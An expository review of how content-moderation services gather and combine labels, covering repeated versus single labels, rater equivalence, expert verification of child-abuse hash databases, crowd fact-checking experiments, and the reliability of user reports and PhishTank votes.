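A low average calibration error can hide bad calibration on the few items that a service removes. If a service accepts 3% of items as violating with a stated confidence of 95%, but only 60% of them violate, the gap adds only about one percentage point to the average error. A moderation service should therefore check the accuracy of its accepted "violating" labels separately.

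Calibration can also change which labellers are worth keeping. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) studied panels of AI judges that picked the better of two responses. Without calibration, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. After calibration on items with known answers, keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate, on all four benchmarks. On one benchmark, with 174 judges, the full panel's penalty was roughly half that of the five-judge panel, on a measure where the penalty grows steeply for confident mistakes. A weak judge's disagreement can mark an item as difficult, and known answers make it possible to estimate how much to discount that judge. But the full panels cast many times more votes than the panels of five, so Li's results support keeping weak votes a service already has more strongly than they support paying for more.

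### More items, or more labels per item

A developer with 30,000 reviews to spend on training data could label 30,000 items once or 10,000 items three times. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this choice in *Get another label?* (2008). *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) summarises their finding that the better choice depends on how much a new item costs to obtain relative to a label.

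With a fixed budget, labelling each item three times instead of once cuts the number of items by two-thirds if the items themselves are free. If finding and preparing an item costs as much as nine labels, a budget worth 30,000 labels buys 3,000 items with one label each or 2,500 with three, a reduction of only a sixth. Ordinary posts are close to the first case because they cost a platform almost nothing, but rare violations can be closer to the second because finding examples can take a long search.

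Labeller accuracy matters too. Khetan and colleagues cite later work by Ipeirotis and co-authors, who found that repeated labels help only when labellers' accuracy is below some threshold. They derive such a threshold from an upper limit on a trained classifier's extra error. With a fixed number of labels and r labels per item, that limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β)

Here β is the average probability that an item's combined labels assign to the wrong answer. More labels per item reduce β but increase √r, which accounts for the classifier seeing fewer items. For labellers who are right 90% of the time, the expression is 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three, so single labels are better. For labellers who are right 70% of the time, it is 6.25 with one label and 4.67 with three, so repeated labels are better. Single labels have the lowest limit once accuracy reaches 82.5%.

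The calculation assumes equally common labels and labellers with identical, independent errors. It also assumes a method that can estimate labellers' error rates from one label per item. The ordinary Dawid–Skene algorithm cannot do this, because with only one label per item it estimates that every labeller has an error rate of zero. Khetan and colleagues' method trains a classifier on the raw labels and treats its predictions as provisional answers. It estimates each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with these predictions, reweights the labels and trains the classifier again.

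They tested this on images with simulated labellers, a fifth of whom were always right while the rest guessed among ten categories, so the average labeller was right only 28% of the time. With the total number of labels fixed, their method still did best with one label per image. A classifier trained with weights from the ordinary algorithm improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. A developer using the ordinary algorithm may therefore need repeated labels even when extra items are free.

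Using a single label per photograph also worked best with real workers, who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in everyday photographs. In a separate comparison using all nine available labels per photograph, the new method scored 0.451 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, compared with 0.433 for majority voting and 0.512 for training on the dataset's final labels. The new method therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between majority voting and training on the final labels.

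Beskorovainyi's 2026 experiments also favour labelling more items, at least for a simple classifier. A classifier that used only which words appeared in a product name averaged an F1 of 0.944 after training on 528 correctly labelled names. It averaged 0.952 after training on 1,320 names with majority labels from three simulated votes each, although roughly a fifth of those labels were wrong. Collecting seven votes for each of the 528 names would have taken almost as many votes in total and still left some labels wrong.

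Clean labels helped a better classifier more. One that used short strings of letters scored 0.956 with majority labels, 0.973 with Dawid–Skene labels and 0.997 with correct ones. The word-based classifier scored 0.952 with either majority or Dawid–Skene labels. A developer can check whether more items would help by training on increasing shares of the data. If the score is still rising, they probably will. If it has levelled off, as Twitter's had, more reviews of the same kind of item are unlikely to help much, and the money may be better spent on the test set.

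### Training data, test data and enforcement lists

Training data can contain many random errors because a classifier learns from patterns across items. If reviewers have a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f that do not depend on the content, the share of similar posts that they mark as violating is

f + (s − f) × (share that truly violate)

This share rises with the true one whenever s is greater than f. With enough data, a classifier trained on such labels will still rank posts in the right order, although its scores will need rescaling. But for errors that depend on a post's content, such as mistaking film quotations for threats, more data only makes the classifier repeat them more consistently.

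Random errors in test data do not cancel out in this way. The table compares three ways to use 30,000 reviews in the running example, where 2% of items violate and each reviewer has a sensitivity of 85% and a false-positive rate of 5%. In the third plan, items whose first vote is "violating" get more reviews until either label has three votes. The last two columns show how a perfect classifier would score if a developer graded it against these labels.

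| Plan | Items labelled | Violations found | Harmless items marked | Perfect classifier's measured sensitivity | Its measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review each | 30,000 | 510 of 600 | 1,470 | 26% | 85% |
| Three each, majority vote | 10,000 | 188 of 200 | 71 | 73% | 94% |
| More reviews after a "violating" vote | 25,100 | 422 of 503 | 17 | 96% | 84% |

With single reviews, the perfect classifier appears to miss three-quarters of violations, because most of the posts labelled as violations in the key are harmless. The third plan removes nearly all of these errors, but its key still labels 81 real violations as harmless, which lowers the classifier's measured precision when it correctly flags them. Ranking classifiers against any of these keys is safer than trusting their absolute scores, but the ranking can still be wrong if one classifier shares the reviewers' mistakes.

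Enforcement lists, such as the databases of known violating images that platforms match against new posts, need the most accurate labels. One wrong entry can lead a platform to remove every copy of a harmless image. Even the third plan would put 17 harmless items on a list of 439. An expert could check all 439 for a small fraction of the cost of the 30,000 reviews, and these are the only items where a mistake leads to a removal. Finding the missed violations would cost far more, because they are scattered among about 24,700 items labelled harmless.

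### How many people a classifier is worth

When a test set is built from opinions, a classifier's score also depends on how many people judged each post. Suppose 60% of people would call each post in a set degrading. A classifier that always answers "degrading" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It scores 65% against the majority of three people and nearly 100% against the majority of a very large panel, although 40% of people still disagree with each answer.

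When the true label is a matter of opinion, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against one person at a time and averaging the scores. They recommend the same when a rule has a definite answer but mistakes on obvious cases do more harm than mistakes on borderline ones, because this method penalises a classifier most for contradicting nearly everyone. If there is a definite answer and all mistakes are equally harmful, the developer should obtain the real answers, for instance from an investigation. Resnick and colleagues found no panel size that could reliably replace them.

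Averaged scores look low because people also disagree with one another. To put these scores in context, Resnick and colleagues define *rater equivalence* as the size of the smallest human panel that would score higher than the classifier. A developer collects several labels for each item and sets aside one person's label as the answer. The developer then combines the remaining labels into panels of one, two, three or more and scores each panel against that answer. The results form a "power curve", which shows how the score changes with panel size. Scoring the classifier against the same answers shows where it falls on the curve.

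For example, suppose 80% of people would call half of the posts in a set violating, and 20% would say the same of the other half. One person agrees with another 68% of the time. A majority of three agrees with a new person 74% of the time, and a majority of five 77%. A classifier that agrees with a new person 75% of the time therefore has a rater equivalence of five. Even an unlimited panel could not exceed 80%, so the classifier's score is better than it may look.

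A poor method of combining the human labels makes panels look worse and so makes the classifier look better by comparison. Resnick and colleagues give a method that predicts the next person's label from the labels so far, and prove that it is the best possible for one common scoring rule.

If everyone on the panel misunderstands a policy in the same way, a classifier that has learned the same misunderstanding will have a high rater equivalence. A platform can avoid this by using experts' labels as the answers and ordinary reviewers as the panel. The rater equivalence is then the number of ordinary reviewers it would take to match the experts' labels as closely as the classifier does.

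## Experiments with expert reviewers and lay crowds

Experts disagree with one another too, so a test set built on their labels will contain some errors. Such errors do the most harm when one accepted label triggers many automatic removals, as it does for images of child sexual abuse. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) studied how organisations verify this material before adding it to shared databases, and what a third expert vote adds to the first two. They interviewed people who do this work, ran an experiment with the Dutch police, and asked the police reviewers why they had disagreed.

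### How one wrong entry spreads

The databases store hashes instead of images. A *hash* is a string of data that a program computes from a file to identify it. A cryptographic hash changes if even one pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, encodes what an image looks like, so it can also match altered copies. Online services hash their users' files and remove any files whose hashes match the databases, without another human review.

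Police forces and hotlines (non-profit organisations that take reports from the public) supply most of the entries. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, 11 graders and five quality-assurance staff had assessed and hashed about 2.88 million files by the end of 2024. One more vote on each file would have added about 262,000 viewings per grader.

Because many services share these databases, one wrong entry can lead all of them to remove a harmless image. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, documents an error of this kind inside one company. Meta had added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to a bank of images linked to criminal organisations, although the cartoon broke no rule. Meta's software then automatically removed identical posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 won. The successful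 appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the cartoon stayed in the bank for about another month, until the Board took up the case.

Meta blamed a human reviewer's mistake, even though two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters that bank. A system that requires reviewers to agree therefore also needs a way to remove bad entries later. The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images when users often win appeals against their removal. Meta is implementing this recommendation in part, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

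### Two votes or three

In early 2025, Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations: three hotlines, the Dutch National Police, INTERPOL, a Dutch regulator and an industry group that shares hashes of terrorist material. People in the field often call triple verification the gold standard. It means that three trained reviewers must agree. Only two of the five organisations that run hash databases require it. The study labels these five A to E for confidentiality.

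| Organisation | Votes required | Earlier votes visible? | Reviewers | Database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | No | Over 50 | 2–10 million |
| B | No fixed number | Unknown | Unknown | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Yes | Under 20 | Under 500,000 |
| D | One or more, depending on the item | In some workflows | 20–50 | 2–10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | Over 50 | Over 10 million |

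C's database is small mainly because it accepts only severe abuse of real children under 13. At A, reviewers can see how many votes an item has but not how others voted. Disputed items stay in A's queue and enter the database only after three positive identifications. Rottier and colleagues write that three identical votes complete the verification, which suggests that three votes for "other" also settle an item. If only positive votes could settle items, harmless ones would eventually enter the database by mistake.

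D requires several reviews for ambiguous material, especially if it may show someone aged 14 or over, while a clear case may need only one. B lets its member organisations add hashes directly and dispute one another's entries afterwards.

E dropped its third vote after an internal evaluation found that it added little. The study gives no figures, so it is unclear how many errors the third reviewer caught. An interviewee whose organisation had made this change said the aim was to spare reviewers repeated exposure, and called triple verification a "massive waste of time and reviewers".

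Of the 14 interviewees, seven favoured two votes in future and seven favoured three. Those who valued a third vote mentioned differences between national laws, the difficulty of judging age, and slips such as clicking the wrong button. One preferred a smaller, more accurate database to a larger, less reliable one. However, all 14 described the psychological strain of the work, and 13 described growing volumes of material. Six wanted the number of votes to depend on the complexity of the case.

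A third reviewer's vote helps more with accidental errors than with differences between countries' laws, because three reviewers trained in one country's law may all apply a rule that another country does not have.

The even split is weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. Rottier and colleagues recruited through the Dutch regulator's contacts, and eight of the 14 interviewees worked for two Dutch organisations that don't run a hash database. Four of the 14 answered in one group interview, where they could have influenced one another.

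### Hidden and visible votes

For the experiment, a police expert first classified 2,031 images and videos. Two other police experts, who do this work every day, then classified them again as CSAM (child sexual abuse material), animal pornography or "other". They reviewed the first 1,000 items without seeing any earlier votes. For the other 1,031, they could open a tab showing the votes already cast.

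| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, all files | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Cohen's kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Nearly all the gain came from images. Videos gave reviewers clearer cues, so they probably had less reason to look at a colleague's vote.

These figures do not show that visible votes made the labels more accurate. If the second reviewer had copied the first on every item, agreement would have been 100% and no label would have improved. Rottier and colleagues warn of this, and one reviewer admitted checking colleagues' answers when unsure. Reviewers also said they were more likely to follow a colleague they knew and trusted, but not if they felt unable to defend the label in court.

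The experiment does not show that visibility caused the whole rise in agreement, because the two conditions used different items. The second set may have been easier, or the reviewers may have come to agree more with practice, since all the blind reviews came first. The published figures imply that chance would have produced 68% agreement in the blind phase and 73% in the visible phase, so the reviewers' labels were more unevenly spread across the categories in the second set. Only two reviewers took part in both phases, and another pair might have influenced each other more or less.

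One comparison within the visible phase also weakly suggests that earlier votes influenced reviewers. Agreement was 96.2% when one of the reviewers voted second and 98.0% when the same reviewer voted third and could see two earlier votes. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and even that overstates the evidence. The police software groups near-identical files for review but records them separately, so the test treated 1,373 files as independent when reviewers had judged only 1,031 items.

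In a stronger experiment, only some of the reviewers of each item would see earlier votes. Researchers could also plant wrong votes on items with known answers to measure how often reviewers copy a visible mistake.

### What the third vote added

In the visible phase, at least one of the three votes differed for 8.4% of files. Rottier and colleagues conclude that a third vote exposes disagreement in about 8% of cases, and they discuss this as a possible false-positive rate. But the study defined the truth as agreement among the three votes, so it has no separate answer key for calculating an error rate. The odd vote out may be correct, and a wrong vote may be a missed violation instead of a false positive. Three reviewers can also agree on a wrong label, which the study would count as correct.

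A second vote alone would have exposed many of the same disagreements. The 89.4% agreement in blind review must be between the two added reviewers, because the original vote was not accessible in the police system during that phase. If the 97.1% is also agreement between those two, they disagreed with each other on only 2.9% of files. When the original reviewer and the first added reviewer agree but the second added reviewer dissents, the two added reviewers disagree, so this can have happened on at most 2.9% of files. On the other disputed files, 5.5% of the total, both added reviewers disagreed with the original one, so two votes were enough to reveal the dispute.

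The third vote would probably have broken up more pairs if it had been independent. By the same reasoning, the benefit of a third vote in blind review is between zero and 10.6%, and the experiment cannot narrow that range.

### Why the police reviewers disagreed

Both added reviewers then discussed 49 of the disputed items in a two-hour focus group. They mentioned the following reasons most often.

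| Reason | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Whether the item belonged to a known series | 22 |
| The person's age | 20 |
| Whether the pose or framing was sexual | 17 |
| The effect of a caption or other text | 7 |
| How to classify possible animal pornography | 6 |

The researchers chose these items partly by hand and included every dispute about animal pornography, so the counts do not measure how common each reason is in ordinary work.

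The series problem arises because Dutch law can treat an image as illegal when it belongs to a set that contains explicit abuse, even if the image looks neutral on its own. A reviewer who recognises the set will mark the image as CSAM, while one who doesn't will mark it "other". A third vote is a poor solution, because two reviewers who don't recognise the series could outvote the one who does. Giving every reviewer the same information would be better. Rottier and colleagues recommend software that groups related images, which some organisations already use. It could tell reviewers that an image belongs to a series without revealing how a colleague voted.

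Age is harder to settle because the reviewers often had no further information that could decide it. When unsure, they tended to choose "other" to avoid a false accusation, but their thresholds for doing so differed. Under a unanimous rule, the most cautious of the three effectively decides whether an item enters the database, so even more violations are missed.

Workload causes a different kind of error. One reviewer said they had gone through 120,000 images the day before and had probably missed something. Over an eight-hour day, that is about four images a second. Organisations could give reviewers more time for each vote by asking for fewer votes per item, but nobody has tested whether two slower votes produce more reliable labels than three fast ones on this material.

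Rottier and colleagues recommend three blind votes for material that may become criminal evidence, and two for databases that platforms use to remove content. Reviewers could also flag an item as uncertain to request a third opinion, which would direct the extra work to the hard cases that D already treats differently. Flagging would not catch mistakes that two reviewers make confidently, and the experiment did not test whether reviewers know when they are likely to be wrong.

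### Small crowds and fact-checkers

A platform can ask anyone to judge a news article, whereas the law bars the general public from viewing abuse images. Because professional fact-checkers are scarce, several research groups have tested whether a crowd of ordinary people can substitute for them.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues obtained the most encouraging results in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021). They used 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected, mostly because they were spreading widely, concerned politics or health, or seemed likely to be false. Three fact-checkers independently researched each article. The crowd consisted of 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each judged 20 articles from only the headline and opening sentence. Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

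The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other, so the lay crowds had a modest standard to match. All the fact-checkers put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62. When lay people could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight of them had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' correlation with each other. With 22 people, it rose to 0.66 and was significantly higher. Without the publisher's name, a crowd needed 12 people for its correlation to be not significantly lower.

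This comparison flatters the crowd. An average of three fact-checkers is easier to match than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If the three varied about equally in their ratings, a crowd whose correlation with their average is 0.66 would have a correlation with a single fact-checker of roughly

0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.57

That is slightly below the 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. The crowd read only a headline and a sentence, while the fact-checkers could spend up to half an hour on each article. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

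Allen and colleagues also tested how well the crowd could sort articles into true and not true. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 who knew the publisher would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. The crowd sorted about 83% of articles correctly when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% when they had not. A platform that removed articles based on the crowd's ratings would therefore make many mistakes, and the researchers suggest using the average rating to rank posts lower instead.

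Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They collected 12,883 judgements of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication, with about 90 lay people judging each article. They treated the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers as the correct answer. *A Modest Ox* (2021), a Tech Policy Press article by two of the researchers, gives the detailed results. A single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. The most common answer in a lay crowd was correct less than 63% of the time, whether or not the researchers balanced the crowd politically. Crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%.

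Machine learning narrowed the gap with the fact-checkers, whose benchmark on that set of articles was 69.4%. Two models reached 68%, one using the answers of 25 ordinary people and the other using those of 10 people with high political knowledge. However, most of the other models did no better than simple voting, and because the best two were picked after seeing the results of many, they may look better than they would on new articles.

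### Why the results differ

*A Modest Ox* suggests three reasons why Godel's and Allen's results differ. All of Godel's articles came from sites known for publishing false stories, whereas Allen's also included mainstream publishers, whose articles lay people seem to judge better. Godel's raters saw the news when it was new, before other outlets had checked it, but many of Allen's articles were months or years old. Godel's raters also received the full article, while Allen's saw only the headline and opening.

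The scoring method may also matter. Allen and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale, which preserves the difference between a slightly doubtful rater and a certain one, whereas taking the most common category loses it.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) used a single procedure to collect ratings of most of the articles from both studies. Their 368 articles included the mainstream ones that Godel and colleagues had collected but left out of their published analysis. For each article, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading it was under each of three conditions. In the first, they only opened the article. In the second, they also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. In the third, they reviewed links that workers in the second condition had submitted.

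Four experienced journalists rated the same articles. As in the rater-equivalence method, Resnick and colleagues held out one journalist's ratings and compared how well the crowd and panels of one, two or three of the other journalists predicted them. This avoids the mismatch in Allen's comparison, because the crowd and the panel are scored against the same journalist. Workers who searched for evidence did best, and a panel of 16 or more of them predicted the held-out journalist's ratings better than a panel of three journalists did.

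The workers rated these articles at least three weeks after publication, when a search could turn up other outlets' reporting, so the result does not show that a crowd could do as well on breaking news, the harder task that Godel and colleagues had set. Some of the benefit may also have come from differences between the workers in each condition. About 28% of the people assigned to search passed the qualification stage, against 41% of those who only had to read, so the searchers who remained may already have been more conscientious.

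Recruitment and task design also affect how well crowds do. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking* (La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies in which crowds sorted true from false statements with 57% to 84% accuracy. In two of the weaker studies, each worker had to give 99 ratings, many of them based on definitions that some workers found confusing. La Barbera and colleagues repeated these two studies with workers from a better recruitment platform and an improved task, and agreement with experts rose significantly. They changed several things at once and did not try to separate the effects. A platform using crowds should therefore test its own raters, instructions and material, because a crowd size that worked in one study may not work elsewhere.

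All of these experiments assigned articles to raters. Allen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply where people choose what to rate, since an organised group could then concentrate on the articles it wanted to promote or suppress. The experiments also relied on two American parties of roughly equal size. In a country with one dominant group, falsehoods about a minority could receive high average ratings.

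### Political bias and mixed teams

Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, studied whether crowd workers could recognise political posts. They told the workers, falsely, that a real website was banning all political content and needed moderators. The analysis covers 468 American workers and 1,149 tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some accounts targeted liberals, some targeted conservatives, and some mostly shared news. Two researchers with relevant experience had decided which posts were political, and in a trial round they agreed about 91% of the time.

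The experiment also varied the workers' instructions. Some workers answered only whether a post was political, and their labels had 73% precision and 69% sensitivity. Others applied Twitter's written policy on political content, which raised precision to 79% and left sensitivity almost unchanged at 67%.

Workers were less accurate on posts from liberal-targeting accounts (69% to 73%) than on posts from conservative-targeting ones (83% to 84%). The workers' own party made no significant difference. The gap may come largely from the mix of posts. The researchers labelled only about 12% of the liberal-targeting posts as political, compared with about half of the conservative-targeting ones. Even if workers had missed every political post in the liberal-targeting group, this would explain less than half of their mistakes there. In more than half of those mistakes, then, workers considered a post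 political and the researchers did not. Some of these cases may reflect a real disagreement about what counts as political.

Thebault-Spieker and colleagues next combined the workers into teams of up to three. They recommend a "one-yes" rule, which accepts a label if at least one member gives it. The reported precision rose to between 88% and 91%, while sensitivity fell to between 35% and 41%. An ordinary 1-of-3 rule cannot lower sensitivity in this way, because it marks every post that any member marks and so catches at least as many political posts as the average member does. If the members' errors were independent, it would raise a sensitivity of 69% to 97%.

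The one-yes rule's reported accuracy of 81% to 94% does not fit either. If 38% of posts were political, as in the researchers' full collection, a rule that missed at least 59% of them could be right on at most about 78% of all posts. These team results must come from a different calculation than the rule as described, so a service should not use them to choose between requiring one vote and requiring a majority.

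The same problem affects the study's main finding about diversity. Teams with mixed political views had more than twice the odds of a correct decision, but the researchers measured this with the one-yes rule. Neither party was more accurate, but mixed teams could still help in principle if Democrats and Republicans made their mistakes on different posts. Finding out whether they did would require recalculating the results with an ordinary rule.

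The news studies give firmer evidence on political balance. In Allen's experiment, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a balanced crowd of the same size, so including both parties reduced accuracy little. Selecting people with high political knowledge did not significantly improve a crowd of that size either, although it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with one another. Resnick and colleagues reduced the disagreement between liberals and conservatives by having workers look for evidence, or review evidence others had found, before giving a rating.

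## User reports on working platforms

Unlike the raters in those experiments, users of a working platform choose what to judge, and some of them report a rival's post just to get it removed. Platforms still depend on user reports, and Meta has relied on them more heavily since 2025.

### What people report as "false news"

Etienne and Çelebi (2023), in *Listen to What They Say*, studied reports that Facebook and Instagram users had filed under "false news". Both authors worked at Meta. They sampled items from the 97.4 million such reports that users in France, the UK and the US filed in June 2020. They left out items that users had since deleted or that were not in English or French, and classified the remaining 8,975 themselves.

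Fact-checkers had confirmed only 7% of these items as false. But they do not review everything that users report, and a report filed under the wrong category can still point to a real violation. Etienne and Çelebi therefore divided the other items into four kinds of "noise".

| Group | Share of items | Typical content | Likely reason for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed false news | 7% | Hoaxes | The user recognised a hoax |
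| False noise | 35% | A disputable claim that fact-checkers had not confirmed as false | The user misjudged the claim, or did not know which claims fact-checkers prioritise |
| Quasi-noise | 20% | Scams, spam, nudity, violence | The user picked the wrong category |
| Soft noise | 3% | Suggestive images, personal accusations, some jokes | Unclear |
| Hard noise | 34% | Opinions, gym selfies, pictures of couples | The user disliked the post or its author |

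By this count, 62% of the items were probably relevant to some moderator and about a third were probably irrelevant. The 62% is a generous estimate because Etienne and Çelebi assumed that if an item contained any claim someone could reasonably dispute, the user had reported it for that reason. A user who reported an accurate post about face masks out of dislike for its author would count as sincere. Counting only confirmed violations gives a much lower figure of about 20%, the sum of the 7% and the roughly 13% that moderators had found to break some other rule. The true share of useful reports is probably between 20% and 62%.

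These percentages are shares of items, and the shares of reports could be quite different. In the US, reported items averaged only about 1.2 reports each on Facebook but around 500 on Instagram, where 83 million reports concerned perhaps 170,000 items. The sample deliberately included few duplicates, so the posts that drew most of the reports had little influence on the results.

Some of the repetition came from individuals. Forty-three Instagram users each filed more than 1,000 reports in 90 days. One of them filed 1,175 reports on just 37 items. Ten of those items were in the sample, and fact-checkers had confirmed eight of them as false. This user was far more accurate than most, but a system that counts reports would have counted this one person an average of about 32 times per item. Counting accounts instead of reports prevents this unless one person uses several accounts.

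On Instagram, items with disputable claims drew more reports on average than other items. Below about 20,000 reports, however, the number of reports was a poor guide to whether an item contained such a claim or only an opinion or an obvious joke. It was also no help in telling scams and violent images apart from irrelevant items such as selfies.

Etienne and Çelebi then trained a classifier on ten kinds of report, including "spam", "hate speech" and "I don't like it". The classifier had no access to the posts. Its F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) was 0.56 for finding disputable claims and 0.63 for finding items that belonged with other moderators. Its best score on the second task was 0.84, for French Instagram posts. But spam and scams made up 58% of that sample, so a program that assigned every item to other moderators would have scored at least 0.73. A classifier like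 this could help send spam reports to the spam team, but its scores are too low to justify removing posts.

### Why a fixed number of reports is a poor rule

Suppose a platform removes any item that gets five reports. Harmless items draw one report per 100,000 views, and violating items draw one per 1,000. If viewers report independently, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution. With m reports expected, the chance of at least five is

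1 − Σ e^(−m) × m^j / j!, summed from j = 0 to j = 4

| Views | Harmless items removed | Violating items removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost none | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | Almost none | 97% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | Nearly all |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | Nearly all |

The rule removes 97% of harmless items that a million people see, but only 0.4% of violating items that a thousand people see. Changing the threshold does not help, because a harmless item with a million views and a violating item with 10,000 views both draw ten reports on average.

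### Rates per view

Dividing reports by views removes this effect of audience size. If violating items draw reports at a rate of a per view and harmless items at a rate of b, then r reports in V views change the odds of a violation as follows:

new odds = old odds × (a / b)^r × e^(−(a − b)V)

In the example, each report multiplies the odds of a violation by 100 and each 1,000 views divide them by 2.7, so one report per 4,650 views leaves the odds unchanged. Ten reports are overwhelming evidence of a violation if 10,000 people have seen the item, but overwhelming evidence that it is harmless if a million have.

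Report rates are less useful for items with few views. If 1% of items violate, an item with one report in 1,000 views has a 27% chance of being a violation, and one with two reports has a 97% chance. But 37% of violating items with 1,000 views get no reports and another 37% get only one, so a platform that waited for the second report would catch 26% of them.

The second report may also not be independent of the first. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 22 people who had recently reported posts. They often readily agreed to report something when friends or relatives who had already reported it encouraged them to.

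Report rates also depend on the audience. A harmless political post will draw more reports per view if someone shares it with the other side's supporters. Illegal material in a private group may draw no reports, however many views it gets, because everyone there wants to see it.

### Track records and review

Etienne and Çelebi recommend weighting each report by how relevant the user's past reports were. They argue that this would predict false news better than the number of reports does, but they did not test it. Reputation algorithms could supply the weights if the platform finds out which past reports were right. New users have no record, and people who report once or twice a year never build much of one. Also, if reviewers do not understand a coded insult, a user who keeps reporting it correctly will look unreliable.

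A third option is to use reports only to decide what reviewers look at, so that reports alone can never remove a post. This takes more reviewer time, although grouping reports by item greatly reduces the work. The 97.4 million "false news" reports concerned only about 3.9 million different items. At 30 seconds each, reviewing those items would still take about 200 people working for a month, for a single report category in three countries.

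Review does not always stop a bad report. Crawford and Gillespie describe a case in which Facebook removed a picture of two men kissing, from the British television series *EastEnders*, after several users reported it as graphic sexual content. Critics pointed out that pictures of men kissing women stayed up, and Facebook restored the post and apologised. A reviewer who knows that several people have complained is also not judging the post blind.

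### Reports as a weapon

The hard noise in Etienne and Çelebi's sample suggests that many people use the report button to express dislike. Opinions made up 22% of the items from US Facebook. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Kou and Gui, who found that players of online games often report others for playing badly. Thumbs-down clicks on chatbot answers can be just as ambiguous.

Etienne and Çelebi also noticed that when someone wrote a post asking others to report a person or a page, users often reported that post itself.

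Organised groups can do more damage. Etienne and Çelebi cite a 2020 investigation by Grossman and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which documented a network of Pakistan-based accounts that used mass reporting to silence critics. Zhang and colleagues' interviewees worried that others would use reports to silence marginalised people and that the people they reported would retaliate. The researchers had deliberately recruited many participants from marginalised groups, and interviews cannot show how often such campaigns succeed.

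The remedies for honest mistakes can make organised attacks easier. If five reports are enough to remove a post, five accounts can remove any post. Under the rate rule in the example, two accounts can make a post with 1,000 views look 97% likely to violate, so people with small audiences become the easiest targets. Reporters' track records offer some protection, but attackers can build good ones in advance.

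### PhishTank

PhishTank is a public list of phishing websites, which imitate banks and other businesses to steal passwords. It is an early example of a service where users both submitted suspect web addresses and voted on whether those submitted by others were phishing sites. Users could see the running tally only after voting, which made it harder to copy others. In *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, Moore and Clayton analysed 200,908 addresses that users submitted between February and September 2007.

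Of PhishTank's 3,798 participants, 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. Voting was slow. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a company whose employees checked sites themselves. The company confirmed ordinary phishing sites that appeared on both lists within seconds of recording them, and PhishTank confirmed the same sites about 16 hours later. About 12% of submitted sites went offline before voting finished.

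Most verdicts seem to have been right. Voters confirmed 97% of the addresses on which they reached a verdict as phishing, and Moore and Clayton found only 42 verdicts that PhishTank later reversed. Three had labelled phishing sites as legitimate, and 39 had labelled legitimate sites, including ebay.com, as phishing. Twelve of the 42 had been unanimous. There may have been more errors, because PhishTank kept no public record of reversals and nobody could count the mistakes it never corrected.

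Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one, but just 1.2% of those from the most active submitters. People with fewer than 100 submissions supplied under 7% of the addresses but 60% of the rejected ones.

Moore and Clayton also looked for shared mistakes. They identified 161 users who had cast most of their votes on disputed addresses, and found that these users had voted on the same addresses about 90 times as often as chance would predict. They concluded that well-meaning users were probably making the same errors. But because only about 3% of addresses were disputed, people selected for voting on them could overlap up to 33 times as often as chance would predict, even if they had nothing else in common. The data also did not include how each person had voted, so some of the 161 may have been right when others were wrong.

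The study shows how easily a dishonest user could build a good track record. Because 97% of submissions were phishing sites, a criminal who wanted enough influence to clear their own site could vote "phishing" every time and be right 97% of the time. PhishTank told Moore and Clayton that it required users to vote correctly a certain number of times before their votes counted, but this strategy would soon meet the requirement. One gang's addresses made up 60% of all submissions and followed a recognisable pattern, so a program could have voted on them correctly and automatically.

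Excluding users who make mistakes is difficult too. The most active submitter also had the most addresses rejected (578), although these were under 1% of its submissions. A limit on the number of mistakes would therefore have excluded the largest contributor. Barring everyone with more than 5% of their addresses rejected would have excluded 44% of submitters and lost 8,433 genuine reports.

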